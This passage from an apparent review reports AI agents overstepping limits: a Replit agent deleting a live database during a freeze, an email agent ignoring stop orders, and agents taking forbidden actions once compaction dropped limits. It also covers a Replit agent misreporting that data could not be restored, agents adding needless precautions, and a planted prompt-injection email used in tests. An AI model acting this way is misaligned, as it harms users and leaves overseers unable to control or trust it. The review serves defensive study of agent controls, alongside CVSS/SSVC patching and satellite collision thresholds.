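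In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The model wrote this rule for sending email:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool | send_email |
| May run | Yes |
| Sender | Must contain "alice" |
| Recipient | Must contain "@work.com" |
| Subject | Must contain "urgent" |
| Reason | "We need to send urgent responses to emails" |

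Another rule forbade deleting emails, because the task didn't call for it. A request to clear out spam could have produced the opposite rule.

Under the full reason for the first rule, the recipient must also be on the list of work users. But the code accepts anyone with a work address, and even an address at an outside domain whose name begins with "work.com". A person who read only the reason would approve a stricter rule than the one the code enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to catch such mismatches.

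They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report, and ran each task five times.

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Restrictive: no changes of any kind | 0 |

Conseca was therefore no more useful than a crude permissive list, so the case for using it depends on security. To test that, the researchers planted an email containing instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The permissive list would have allowed forwarding every time.

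This result comes from one attack on 20 invented tasks, with an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now a very old model. The design also has two limits that a better model would not remove. The policy writer can't see untrusted text, so it can't predict which actions a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will need. The code also checks each action separately, so if it allows the agent to send one email, it would allow a thousand.

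### Policies written before deployment

A policy written anew for each request may also differ each time. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a language model generate policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that makes its output most repeatable. The policies' average similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. These scores don't measure how often two versions would decide a case differently, but a hospital that had approved one version could not assume that the next would match it.

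Their own system, CSAgent, moves the writing to the development stage. A language model reads the documentation or code of each application, predicts the purposes for which someone might use each function, and drafts conditions for each purpose. Developers can then correct the drafts. For deleting a file, the conditions include:

| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
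| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Tidy a large batch | The files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, a language model picks the purpose that fits it, and ordinary code checks the conditions for that purpose. If an agent tried to delete logs during an investigation, the request would match none of these purposes, so the system would ask the user or make the agent plan again. If the model picks the wrong purpose, the code checks the wrong conditions.

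Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time without protection, 4.8 percent with policies generated as the agent ran, and 2.0 percent with CSAgent. Their headline figure of 99.36 percent of attacks stopped is based on the geometric mean of attack success rates on three benchmarks, which gives extra weight to the lowest rate. An ordinary average gives 98.9 percent. They also prove that the system never runs an unsafe action, but they define a safe action as one that satisfies the policy, so the proof doesn't show that the policy is right.

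On AgentDojo, protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 54 to 35 percent and made tasks take 48 percent longer. Across all three benchmarks, the average delay was about 7 percent. The drop in completed tasks is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers ended a task as soon as one check failed, whereas a real agent could have asked the user.

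### Rules that refer to earlier steps

Some permissions depend on what the agent has already found out. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A rule written beforehand can't specify the recipient or the amount, because the agent learns both from the list of transactions. A policy that only permits the two tools involved would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

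Sapien, like Conseca, has a language model write a policy for each request without seeing untrusted data. But its policies describe permitted sequences of actions, and a later step can refer to the result of an earlier one. In this notation, the hospital's rule about the medication server could read:

page_manager@reply . isolate_server(server = PREDICATE(approved))

The dot means "and then", "@reply" stores the manager's answer, and "approved" is a short function that checks whether the answer approves isolating this server. A plain list of tools that included both paging and isolating would let the agent isolate the server before paging the manager.

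A policy can also leave some rules for Sapien to write later. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy only lets the agent open that page. After the agent opens it, Sapien writes further rules for the tasks listed there. Sapien asks a language model a yes-or-no question when code can't test a condition, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully.

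To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and counted an attack as blocked only if the policy permitted no sequence of actions that would carry it out. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools generated for each task. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks, depending on the model, and the list blocked 83 to 87 percent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien blocked 65 percent and the list blocked 32 percent. These figures are not comparable with CSAgent's, because an attack on CSAgent also had to fool the model.

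Most of the successful attacks manipulated the content of a permitted action. An agent allowed to write an interview summary can write "strong hire" where the interviewers had written a rejection. Similarly, the hospital's rule guarantees that the manager approves before the server goes offline, but a hijacked agent could still send the manager a misleading account of the alert.

With Sapien, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy. The main drawback was the delay, as writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo and an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon. Defender isolated the workstation at QNET in 128 seconds. An agent that has to write a policy before its first action could use most of that time writing it, so a hospital would need its policies for urgent responses ready in advance.

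Tiffany and colleagues state that such a policy can't determine how much risk to take. Whether an action that belongs to the task also needs a person's approval depends on how hard it is to undo and on the user's risk tolerance, and neither can be inferred from the request. They suggest adding a separate confirmation step after Sapien's check. Vague requests are also a weakness, because "handle my inbox" produces a policy that permits nearly any action on an inbox.

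An operator who is accountable for the result may care most about who reads the policy. With CSAgent, the hospital's managers could debate and approve the conditions for isolating a server in a single review. Sapien's rules fit each task more closely, but people would normally see them only afterwards, and only if the hospital logs them.

### When an instruction drops out of the agent's context

All three designs keep the policy outside the agent. Many operators instead put their limits in the prompt, where they can be lost during a long task. A language model can process only so much text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can seem complete even if it omits what the agent must not do.

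Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested agents in simulated workplaces. They independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary left out the operator's limits, and whether the agent had a working tool for the forbidden action. The agent could always finish the task in a permitted way. Each of five models ran every combination five times in each of six settings, for 1,200 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took a forbidden action that had a real effect in the simulation.

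| | No tool for the forbidden action | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the text | 0% | 9% |
| Limits left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros were guaranteed, since an agent can't take an action it has no tool for, so the finding is the rise from 9 to 55 percent. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 percent when the limits were missing and the tool was available.

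In ten further settings, all with urgency and an available tool, agents violated the limits in 62 percent of runs when the limits were omitted and in none when they were included. Without the limits, violation rates for individual models ranged from 30 to 92 percent. Shortening the text did not itself cause violations. In the four settings with the highest rates, agents committed no violations when a summary kept the limits, but did so in 87 percent of runs when it omitted them.

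In a case similar to that of the medication server, the operator told the agent to inspect a failed software release and plan a return to the previous version, but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to wait for the release owner. The summary left out these limits. It read "Objective: recover the production API after a failed deployment" and added that the check had failed and a direct return was available. The agent went ahead with the return. When the limits were restored to the summary, the same model asked the release owner first.

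Ying and colleagues describe the objective as intact in such cases, but the summaries had changed "prepare a plan" to "recover", which would push anyone towards acting. They also wrote the defective summaries on purpose, so the experiment shows what agents do after losing a limit, but not how often real software loses one. Even so, software can easily guard against the loss by keeping the operator's limits in a part of the text that it never summarises.

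Keeping a limit in view is not always enough, as the 9 percent shows. Older models often took risks that they could recognise. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2023 to early 2025 recognised over 98 percent of risky actions from short descriptions, but behaved safely in at most 26 percent of the same situations when acting as agents. The 98 percent overstates how well they recognised risk, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. Using the same model as a separate checker helped a great deal. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised the share of safe behaviour from 18 to 80 percent.

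### Precautions the operator did not need

An agent can also depart from an operator's risk tolerance by being too careful. Suppose the test machine is disposable under the laboratory's policy. An agent that copies the whole disk before isolating the machine protects data the laboratory doesn't need and gives the attacker more time.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents that write software. It used 200 pairs of tasks from 50 real projects, and the tasks in each pair differed in one fact, which made a particular precaution unnecessary. For example, a project might show that a program can regenerate a file, so the file needs no backup. The fact was always a statement about the situation, not an order such as "don't make a backup", so the agent had to draw the conclusion itself. Eight models attempted all 400 tasks three times. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also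 looked for unnecessary precautions in the 9,600 runs, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human judgements.

Even when they had the fact, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 11 to 59 percent of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, down from 79 percent without the fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, mainly because it seldom took such precautions even without the fact. The fact reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's rate the most, from 51 to 18 percent.

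| What the added fact established | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure could not happen | 39% | 30% |
| Someone else was dealing with the risk | 22% | 21% |
| How much checking was enough | 79% | 26% |
| The user had accepted the risk | 54% | 19% |

Agents therefore responded well when the user had set an amount or made a decision, and hardly at all when another person or system was already handling the risk. Where each fact appeared may partly explain this. Decisions to accept a risk and limits on checking were in the user's instructions, while most of the other facts were in the project's files, where an agent could more easily miss them or give them less weight. Either way, an operator who wants fewer precautions should put the reason in the instructions and state an amount.

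Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 93 percent still passed the task's tests. But 20 developers who rated finished work without knowing which model had produced it gave such runs an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They would have accepted 38 percent of the runs with an unnecessary precaution unchanged, compared with 78 percent of the others.

Both experiments tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It exceeded the operator's limits 62 percent of the time in Ying and colleagues' ten further settings when those limits weren't stated, and took unnecessary precautions in 19 percent of the ParanoiaEval runs. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but given these results, telling a model to be more or less careful in general is unlikely to correct both errors. The hospital has to tell the model which risks the hospital accepts.

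### Two incidents

When an agent crosses an operator's stated limit, the limit may have been unclear, the agent may have lost track of it, or there may have been no enforcement outside the agent. Better wording helps only with an unclear limit.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, when the agent deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did so by hand.

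Those instructions were clear, but it is unknown whether they were still in the agent's working text. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially when the agent had just been wrong about the backup. Replit's response is better evidence of the cause. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Until then, the freeze had apparently been only a request to the agent, with no technical control to enforce it.

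The second incident involved Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. This had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands to clear old mail. She had to run to the computer to halt it.

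Fortune writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails. The explanation comes from Yue herself, but it matches the condition that Ying and colleagues later found most dangerous, where the limit is gone but the tool still works. Her weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault because the small inbox never filled the agent's working text. A hospital that tests its agent on a machine with few logs could miss the same problem on a server with years of logs.

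Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, because those orders were new. Like the original instruction, they were only messages, and nothing forced the agent to obey them. Simple permissions would have been enough in both incidents. Read-only access to the live database would have enforced Lemkin's freeze, and Yue could have withheld permission to delete until she had read the suggestions. For the same reason, the duty manager needs a way to cut off the agent's access to the servers from a separate system, without relying on the agent to obey a message.

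## Vulnerability patching and satellite collision avoidance in practice

Lemkin and Yue each wanted one thing from one agent. Differences between operators are easier to study where many of them face the same event and publish how they respond, as happens in two older fields, vulnerability patching and satellite collision avoidance. When a software company announces a flaw, thousands of organisations have to decide how soon to fix it. When a tracking network warns that a satellite may collide with another object, the satellite's operator has to decide whether to move it.

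### One severity score for everyone

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is an update that removes it. Patching the medication server means restarting it, which stops the orders for a few minutes, and a faulty patch could stop them for much longer. Staff time is also limited, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) counts 29,004 vulnerabilities published in 2024. The most widely used ranking method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each vulnerability from 0 to 10.

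Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula. In version 3, the basic score for most flaws is the sum of two parts, rounded and capped at 10:

score = exploitability + impact

Exploitability depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and whether it needs a login or a user's help. Impact depends on how much an attacker could read, alter or shut down. If anyone on the network can exploit a flaw without help and take over everything, it gets 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, for a total of 9.8. The score is the same on the medication server and the test machine, because the formula doesn't include the machine's owner or purpose. CVSS has optional settings for an organisation's own circumstances, but the public database leaves them blank because only the organisation could fill them in.

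The score also leaves out how likely an attack is. Koscinski and colleagues studied 600 flaws that Microsoft announced between April and July 2024. Attackers were known to have exploited 13 of them. A security team that asked for the 20 most severe would have received 198, because so many tied with the twentieth. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, but not the harm they would do. An operator needs both figures, plus its own view of how much the harm matters.

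### CISA's decision tree

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to an action. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adapted it for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's version has four questions, called decision points.

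| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Technical impact | How much control the flaw gives them | Partial, total |
| Automatable | Whether they can automate the early steps of an attack | No, yes |
| Mission and well-being | How much an attack would harm essential work and the public | Low, medium, high |

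The answers can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 ways, and CISA's table assigns each combination one of four outcomes:

- Track: keep an eye on the flaw and patch it on the normal schedule.
- Track*: watch it more closely, but still patch on the normal schedule.
- Attend: involve supervisors and patch sooner than normal.
- Act: involve the organisation's leaders and patch as soon as possible.

The mission rating comes from its own small table. The analyst decides whether the machine's contribution to the organisation's work is minimal, supporting or essential, and whether the harm to the public would be minimal, material or irreversible. The rating is high if the contribution is essential or the harm irreversible, low if both are minimal, and medium otherwise.

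The next table shows the effect of changing only the mission rating when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that gives them total control. It starts with the case where they can't automate the exploitation, then covers the case where they can.

| Mission rating | Attack not automatable | Attack automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Low (test machine) | Track | Attend |
| Medium (payroll server) | Attend | Act |
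| High (medication server) | Act | Act |

Koscinski and colleagues rated their 13 exploited flaws at all three levels. With a low rating, 5 were Track and 8 were Attend. With a medium rating, 5 were Attend and 8 were Act, and with a high rating all 13 were Act. The rating changes an operator's workload much more across all 600 flaws, where a medium rating would require an organisation to hurry to patch 13 and a high rating would require it to hurry to patch 279.

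Three of the four answers are facts about the flaw, and CISA publishes them for everyone. The operator supplies only the fourth, the mission rating. According to Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, CISA's database held 45,621 records by November 2024, none with a mission rating. A manager who disagrees with an outcome can therefore trace it to one answer and see whether the disagreement is about the flaw or the hospital's priorities, which is very hard to do with a score of 9.8.

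The tree loses precision in exchange. Hellsten and colleagues applied it to 659 records of flaws in a model of an electricity company's network, and it rated 621 of them Track. The tree would not help a team with time to patch only fifty of those decide which to choose. The category "public proof of concept" also covers both flaws that attackers will probably exploit next week and flaws they have ignored for years.

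A more serious omission is the disruption that patching causes. In the isolation example, the test machine went offline on weaker evidence than the medication server because isolating it needlessly would disrupt so little. Under CISA's tree, the test machine instead waits longest for a patch, although patching it would disrupt just as little. That order makes sense if only staff time is scarce. But no question in the tree covers what the patch would interrupt, so the hospital has to weigh the restart separately after getting the tree's recommendation to act.

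### Disagreement between raters and between systems

People who use the same scoring system often reach different answers. In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, described by Hellsten and colleagues, 196 professional CVSS users gave ratings of the same flaws that differed from one another's and from their own earlier ratings. Ambiguous definitions caused much of this inconsistency, especially for "Scope", which records whether an attack can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw. SSVC's first version had the same weakness, and its second version defined each answer more precisely. It is hard to tell from these studies whether the new definitions made ratings more consistent for CISA's tree, because Koscinski and colleagues relied on a single team of raters, and Hellsten and colleagues derived most answers by formula.

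Different systems disagree far more. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a machine-learning score based on each flaw's description and the product's history of attacks. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four, and agreement between most pairs of systems was no better than chance.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A flaw can be severe but unlikely to attract attackers, so a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score may both be right. The researchers' method also exaggerates the disagreement. They divided each scale into equal bands, and because EPSS gives most flaws a probability near zero, nearly all of them fell into its lowest band. The low agreement matters mainly to an operator who replaces one system with another and expects the same priorities.

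Koscinski and colleagues also judge EPSS a poor predictor. Of 1,226 flaws that CISA had listed as exploited, only 19.9 percent had reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 before they were listed, and 22.4 percent had no score by then. The missing scores are a real gap, but 0.5 is an odd standard. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as patching, patching is worthwhile once the probability exceeds about 0.01. The study doesn't test the more useful question of whether attackers go on to exploit about 2 percent of the flaws that EPSS puts at 2 percent.

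The probability also depends on how long a flaw stays open. Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day figure, p, to a full year on the assumption that the risk stays constant:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

For 113 flaws, the median rose from 3 percent to 35 percent. A hospital that patches weekly should therefore use a different probability from one that patches yearly, even for the same flaw on the same kind of server.

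One response to the disagreement is to merge the scores. Hellsten and colleagues suggest multiplying CVSS by a number for the SSVC outcome (2 for Track, 10 for Act), dividing by 10, and multiplying by 1 + EPSS. They present this as a rule of thumb, but it gives too little weight to the probability of exploitation. Raising that probability from 0.9 percent to 90 percent makes the expected harm a hundred times as large, but less than doubles the score unless the SSVC outcome also changes. Koscinski and colleagues advise against merging scores and recommend that each organisation interpret them in light of its own systems.

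### Language models as raters

Answering four questions about each of thousands of flaws is slow, so Al Haddad and colleagues tried using language models. They gave four models 384 flaws from CISA's database and asked for the four answers, using twelve styles of prompt. Ordinary code then applied the decision tree to the answers. Each prompt described a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure centre, which stood for high, medium and low mission ratings respectively.

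The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best combination of model and prompt reached:

| Decision point | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 |

All four models overstated the urgency of flaws more often than they understated it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the most accurate, led to about 22,200 correct outcomes and 11,900 that were too urgent. The other three led to more overly urgent outcomes than correct ones. Prompts with worked examples generally did better than those with only instructions.

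Three of the models were low-cost versions from 2024, and the fourth, DeepSeek R1, dates from January 2025, so current models would probably do much better on the technical questions. The mission rating is different because it depends on facts about the operator's machines that the models mostly lacked. A description of a flaw doesn't show which server releases medication orders, and knowing that the operator is "a power plant" gives little indication of which of its machines matter. A hospital can avoid the guesswork by rating each machine once, storing the rating with the machine's other details, and asking the model only about the flaw.

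### Conjunction warnings and collision probability

Satellite operators start from a risk figure that already includes the probability of a collision. The US Space Surveillance Network tracks thousands of objects in orbit, predicts their paths, and sends operators a conjunction data message when two may pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction. Each message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted distance between the objects, and the uncertainty in both positions. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) describes screening that covers the next 7 to 10 days, with updates about every eight hours once the risk passes a set level.

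The operator then calculates the probability that the two objects will touch. Let D be the predicted distance at closest approach, S the uncertainty in that prediction (its standard deviation), and R the combined radius of the two objects. If S is the same in every direction and much larger than R, a good approximation is

P = R² / (2S²) × e^(−D²/(2S²))

Suppose two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and are predicted to miss each other by 200 metres, with an uncertainty of 150 metres. The probability of a collision is then about 1 in 1,100.

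### Different thresholds for the same warning

Operators compare the probability of a collision with a threshold. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) gives the common thresholds as 1 in 10,000 for satellites and 1 in 100,000 for spacecraft with people on board. The European Space Agency (ESA) normally uses 1 in 10,000. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) reports that NASA's conjunction team ignored anything below 1 in 10 million and treated anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, is far more cautious than ESA. According to Luna and colleagues, it started with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and later lowered it to 1 in a million.

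If the estimated chance of a collision is 1 in 20,000, an ESA satellite would normally stay on course, but a Starlink satellite or a crewed spacecraft would move.

By the action threshold formula, ESA's threshold implies that a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, while SpaceX's implies that it is about a million times as bad. SpaceX's higher ratio could have causes other than a greater dislike of risk. Starlink satellites plan some of their own manoeuvres, so each manoeuvre may take less staff time than at an agency where engineers design and check it. A collision could also harm SpaceX more, because the debris would spread through orbits full of its other satellites.

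SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months. The figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

| Six months to the end of | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
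| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The 2025 jump in Starlink's collision-avoidance manoeuvres reflects SpaceX's policy as well as the traffic, because the company lowered its threshold for manoeuvring in that period (de Selding, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*). ESA's satellites average roughly one manoeuvre each per year.

### Fuel, service and accumulated risk

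A manoeuvre uses fuel, which shortens a satellite's working life, and can interrupt its work. Staying put saves both but leaves a small risk, and small risks add up. If an operator ignores n independent warnings that each carry a probability p, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Starlink made about 355,000 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026. If each had removed a one-in-a-million risk of collision, skipping them all would have created a 30 percent chance of at least one collision that year. The owner of a single satellite who skipped 40 such manoeuvres would have faced a 0.004 percent chance.

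One reason to set a lower threshold for a larger fleet is that debris from a collision could hit more of the operator's own satellites. A larger fleet also makes the total more predictable, as with the billing servers, but that is a weaker reason and not enough by itself.

ESA chooses its collision-probability threshold by weighing the risk it removes against the number of manoeuvres it requires. *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues, 2024) reports that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes about 90 percent of the collision risk for a satellite in low orbit and requires one to three manoeuvres a year. The remaining risk comes from events below the threshold, and reducing it further would mean moving the satellite for many events that are each very unlikely to lead to a collision. ESA recorded 36,072 events for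 its Swarm-A satellite between 2015 and 2022. Staff examined 20 of them more closely and moved the satellite twice.

An operator who waits before moving a satellite gets better data and makes fewer needless manoeuvres, but an early manoeuvre needs less fuel because a small push has longer to take effect. Ferrara and colleagues trained a program to choose when to manoeuvre and compared it with the usual practice of deciding 24 hours ahead. The program used less fuel overall on simulated collision warnings. On historical warnings, it used less fuel per manoeuvre but more in total, which means it manoeuvred more often. It would suit an operator with plenty of spare satellites better than one whose instruments have to stay pointed at the ground.

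### When the estimates differ

Two operators that accept the same risk can also respond differently because they calculate the collision probability differently. The French space agency CNES distrusts the uncertainty figures in the messages, so it recalculates the probability over a range of plausible uncertainties and uses the highest result. CNES starts to take notice of an event at 1 in 10,000, which is also ESA's usual threshold.

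Sanchez and colleagues describe a real encounter in which a message arrived a little over a day before closest approach. The ordinary calculation gave a collision probability below 1 in 100,000, while CNES's method gave one above 1 in 1,000. CNES decided 30 hours ahead to move the satellite, and the last three messages before the manoeuvre fitted the higher figure better. An operator who applied ESA's threshold to the ordinary probability in that one message would not have moved the satellite, though the later messages might have changed that decision.

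Sanchez and colleagues propose a method that examines how closely the whole series of messages agrees. If some evidence puts the collision probability above the threshold but the messages conflict, the method labels the case uncertain. It then recommends more measurements if there is time, and otherwise a manoeuvre, or at least a closer look. One setting determines how much conflict makes a case uncertain. The researchers tried three values of this setting on Swarm-A's records, keeping the threshold at 1 in 10,000.

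| Conflict allowed before a case counts as uncertain | Clear recommendations to move | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the maximum | 2 | 293 |
| 50% | 141 | 154 |
| 80% | 220 | 75 |

A technical setting that few managers would see changed the number of clear recommendations by a factor of 110. An operator that approved only the threshold would have let whoever chose that setting determine most of its risk tolerance.

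### How poor tracking lowers the probability

In the earlier example, the objects had a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted distance of 200 metres. The formula gives these results when only the uncertainty changes:

| Uncertainty in the prediction | Probability of collision | Response at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | About 1 in 149,000 | Stay |
| 150 metres | About 1 in 1,100 | Move |
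| 1,000 metres | About 1 in 20,000 | Stay |

If two objects will almost certainly miss each other, the collision probability calculated from good data is low. As the data get worse, the probability rises, but beyond a certain point it falls again because the prediction spreads over such a large area that very little of it lies where the objects would touch. Researchers call this probability dilution. Taken at face value, the falling probability implies that worse tracking can make a satellite safer.

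Balch and colleagues show what this does to a fixed threshold. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, so that D is zero, the formula can't give more than R²/(2S²). Once the uncertainty is large enough, no warning can reach the threshold. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the limits are:

| Threshold | Uncertainty beyond which no warning can reach it |
|---|---|
| 4.4 in 10,000 | About 170 metres |
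| 1 in 10,000 | About 350 metres |
| 1 in a million | About 3.5 kilometres |

Uncertainties of hundreds of metres in satellites' predicted positions are common, and they can grow to kilometres more than a week ahead. Using NASA's high-risk threshold, Balch and colleagues calculated that an operator would recognise a real collision course 91 percent of the time when the uncertainty was ten times the combined radius of the two objects, 65 percent of the time at twenty times, and never above about 34 times. A lower threshold reduces missed collisions, but their rate still depends on data quality, so no single threshold keeps it constant.

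"Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem" traces the problem to probability itself. Any belief not assigned to "these objects will collide" automatically goes to "these objects will miss", even when nobody knows which is true. The paper's theorem generalises this. If we draw a small enough region around the true value of any unknown quantity, a smooth probability distribution will give that region very little weight and give nearly all its weight to the false statement that the true value lies elsewhere. Usually nobody cares about such a small region, but a collision corresponds to one.

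An operator can cap the chance of missing a real collision by drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and moving whenever the two regions overlap. But poor data make the regions large, so they overlap often and the operator burns fuel on many passes that were never dangerous.

Many statisticians would defend the ordinary probability. If 20,000 warnings each carry a 1 in 20,000 chance, about one should end in a collision, and an operator who wants the lowest average loss should use exactly that figure. Balch and colleagues' detection rates apply only to warnings that precede a real collision, and the operator can't tell in advance which those are. This argument is reasonable if the probabilities are accurate over many cases, but collisions are so rare that an operator has little chance to check. The same low probability can also describe a pass that is almost certainly safe or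 one that is poorly tracked, and only the second needs more tracking work.

An intrusion detector could have a similar fault. Suppose an attacker on the medication server deletes half the logs, and the detector, with less evidence, lowers its estimated probability of an intrusion from 0.7 to 0.05. That is below the hospital's escalation threshold of 0.1, so the responder leaves the server connected when it has the least information about it. The error is in the estimate, since the threshold was right for the costs. The hospital could guard against this with a separate rule that sends any alert with missing logs to the duty manager.

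### Effects on other operators

An operator that accepts more risk in orbit also imposes that risk on operators nearby, because a collision scatters debris through orbits they use. A cautious operator can affect others too. Luna and colleagues note that avoidance manoeuvres can shift a satellite's path by up to 40 kilometres, which makes other operators' predictions out of date. If two automated satellites each move to avoid the other without coordinating, their new paths may require further manoeuvres.

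No formal rule decides which operator has to move its satellite to avoid a close pass, and operators mostly settle such cases by email. In 2019, when ESA's Aeolus satellite and a Starlink satellite were on course for a close pass, communication with Starlink's operator broke down, so ESA moved its satellite. Other operators also create work for Starlink. De Selding's *SpaceX* reports the company's complaint that some operators publish wrong positions for their satellites or none at all, which makes them harder for Starlink to avoid.

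A more cautious threshold can therefore increase other operators' work while lowering their risk. An operator that counts only its own fuel and satellites ignores both effects.

Patching has a similar problem inside a single network. Hellsten and colleagues modelled their network on the attack that cut power to as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. The attackers began with phishing emails, took over the system that manages logins, and then reached the controls for the circuit breakers. A mission rating based only on what each machine does would have put the first office computer they compromised near the bottom. Hellsten and colleagues therefore based their ratings on each machine's position in the network. By the same reasoning, the hospital's test machine deserves its low rating only if an attacker can't use it to reach the wards.

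### Comparing other automated decisions

In both fields, a preference about risk can be stated briefly enough to publish. ESA's usual threshold is a single number, and CISA's decision tree fits on a page. Operators who receive the same kind of warning can act at probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, and such a difference can last for years without anyone treating it as a mistake.

These cases are much less helpful for deciding which threshold is right. Once a satellite has moved, nobody can observe whether it would have been hit. Collisions are too rare for operators to be compared by their losses, and Swarm-A's two manoeuvres in eight years are too few to judge by. An operator's threshold doesn't reveal its attitude to risk either, because the threshold also depends on the operator's costs and estimates.

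The choice in collision avoidance is also unusually simple, because a satellite either moves or stays, and the warning arrives in a standard format with most of what the operator needs for the calculation. An agent investigating a security alert has dozens of possible actions, and two hospitals may describe the same attack in different terms. Even the vulnerability reports that prompt patching are less uniform than they look. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) explains that scanners can report different flaws in identical software because they draw on different databases or match names and versions differently. Suppliers sometimes repair an old version of a program without changing its version number much, and a scanner that compares only the numbers will still report the flaw. Two hospitals with the same server and the same risk tolerance could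 therefore patch at different times because they bought different scanners.

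## Keeping decisions legible and auditable

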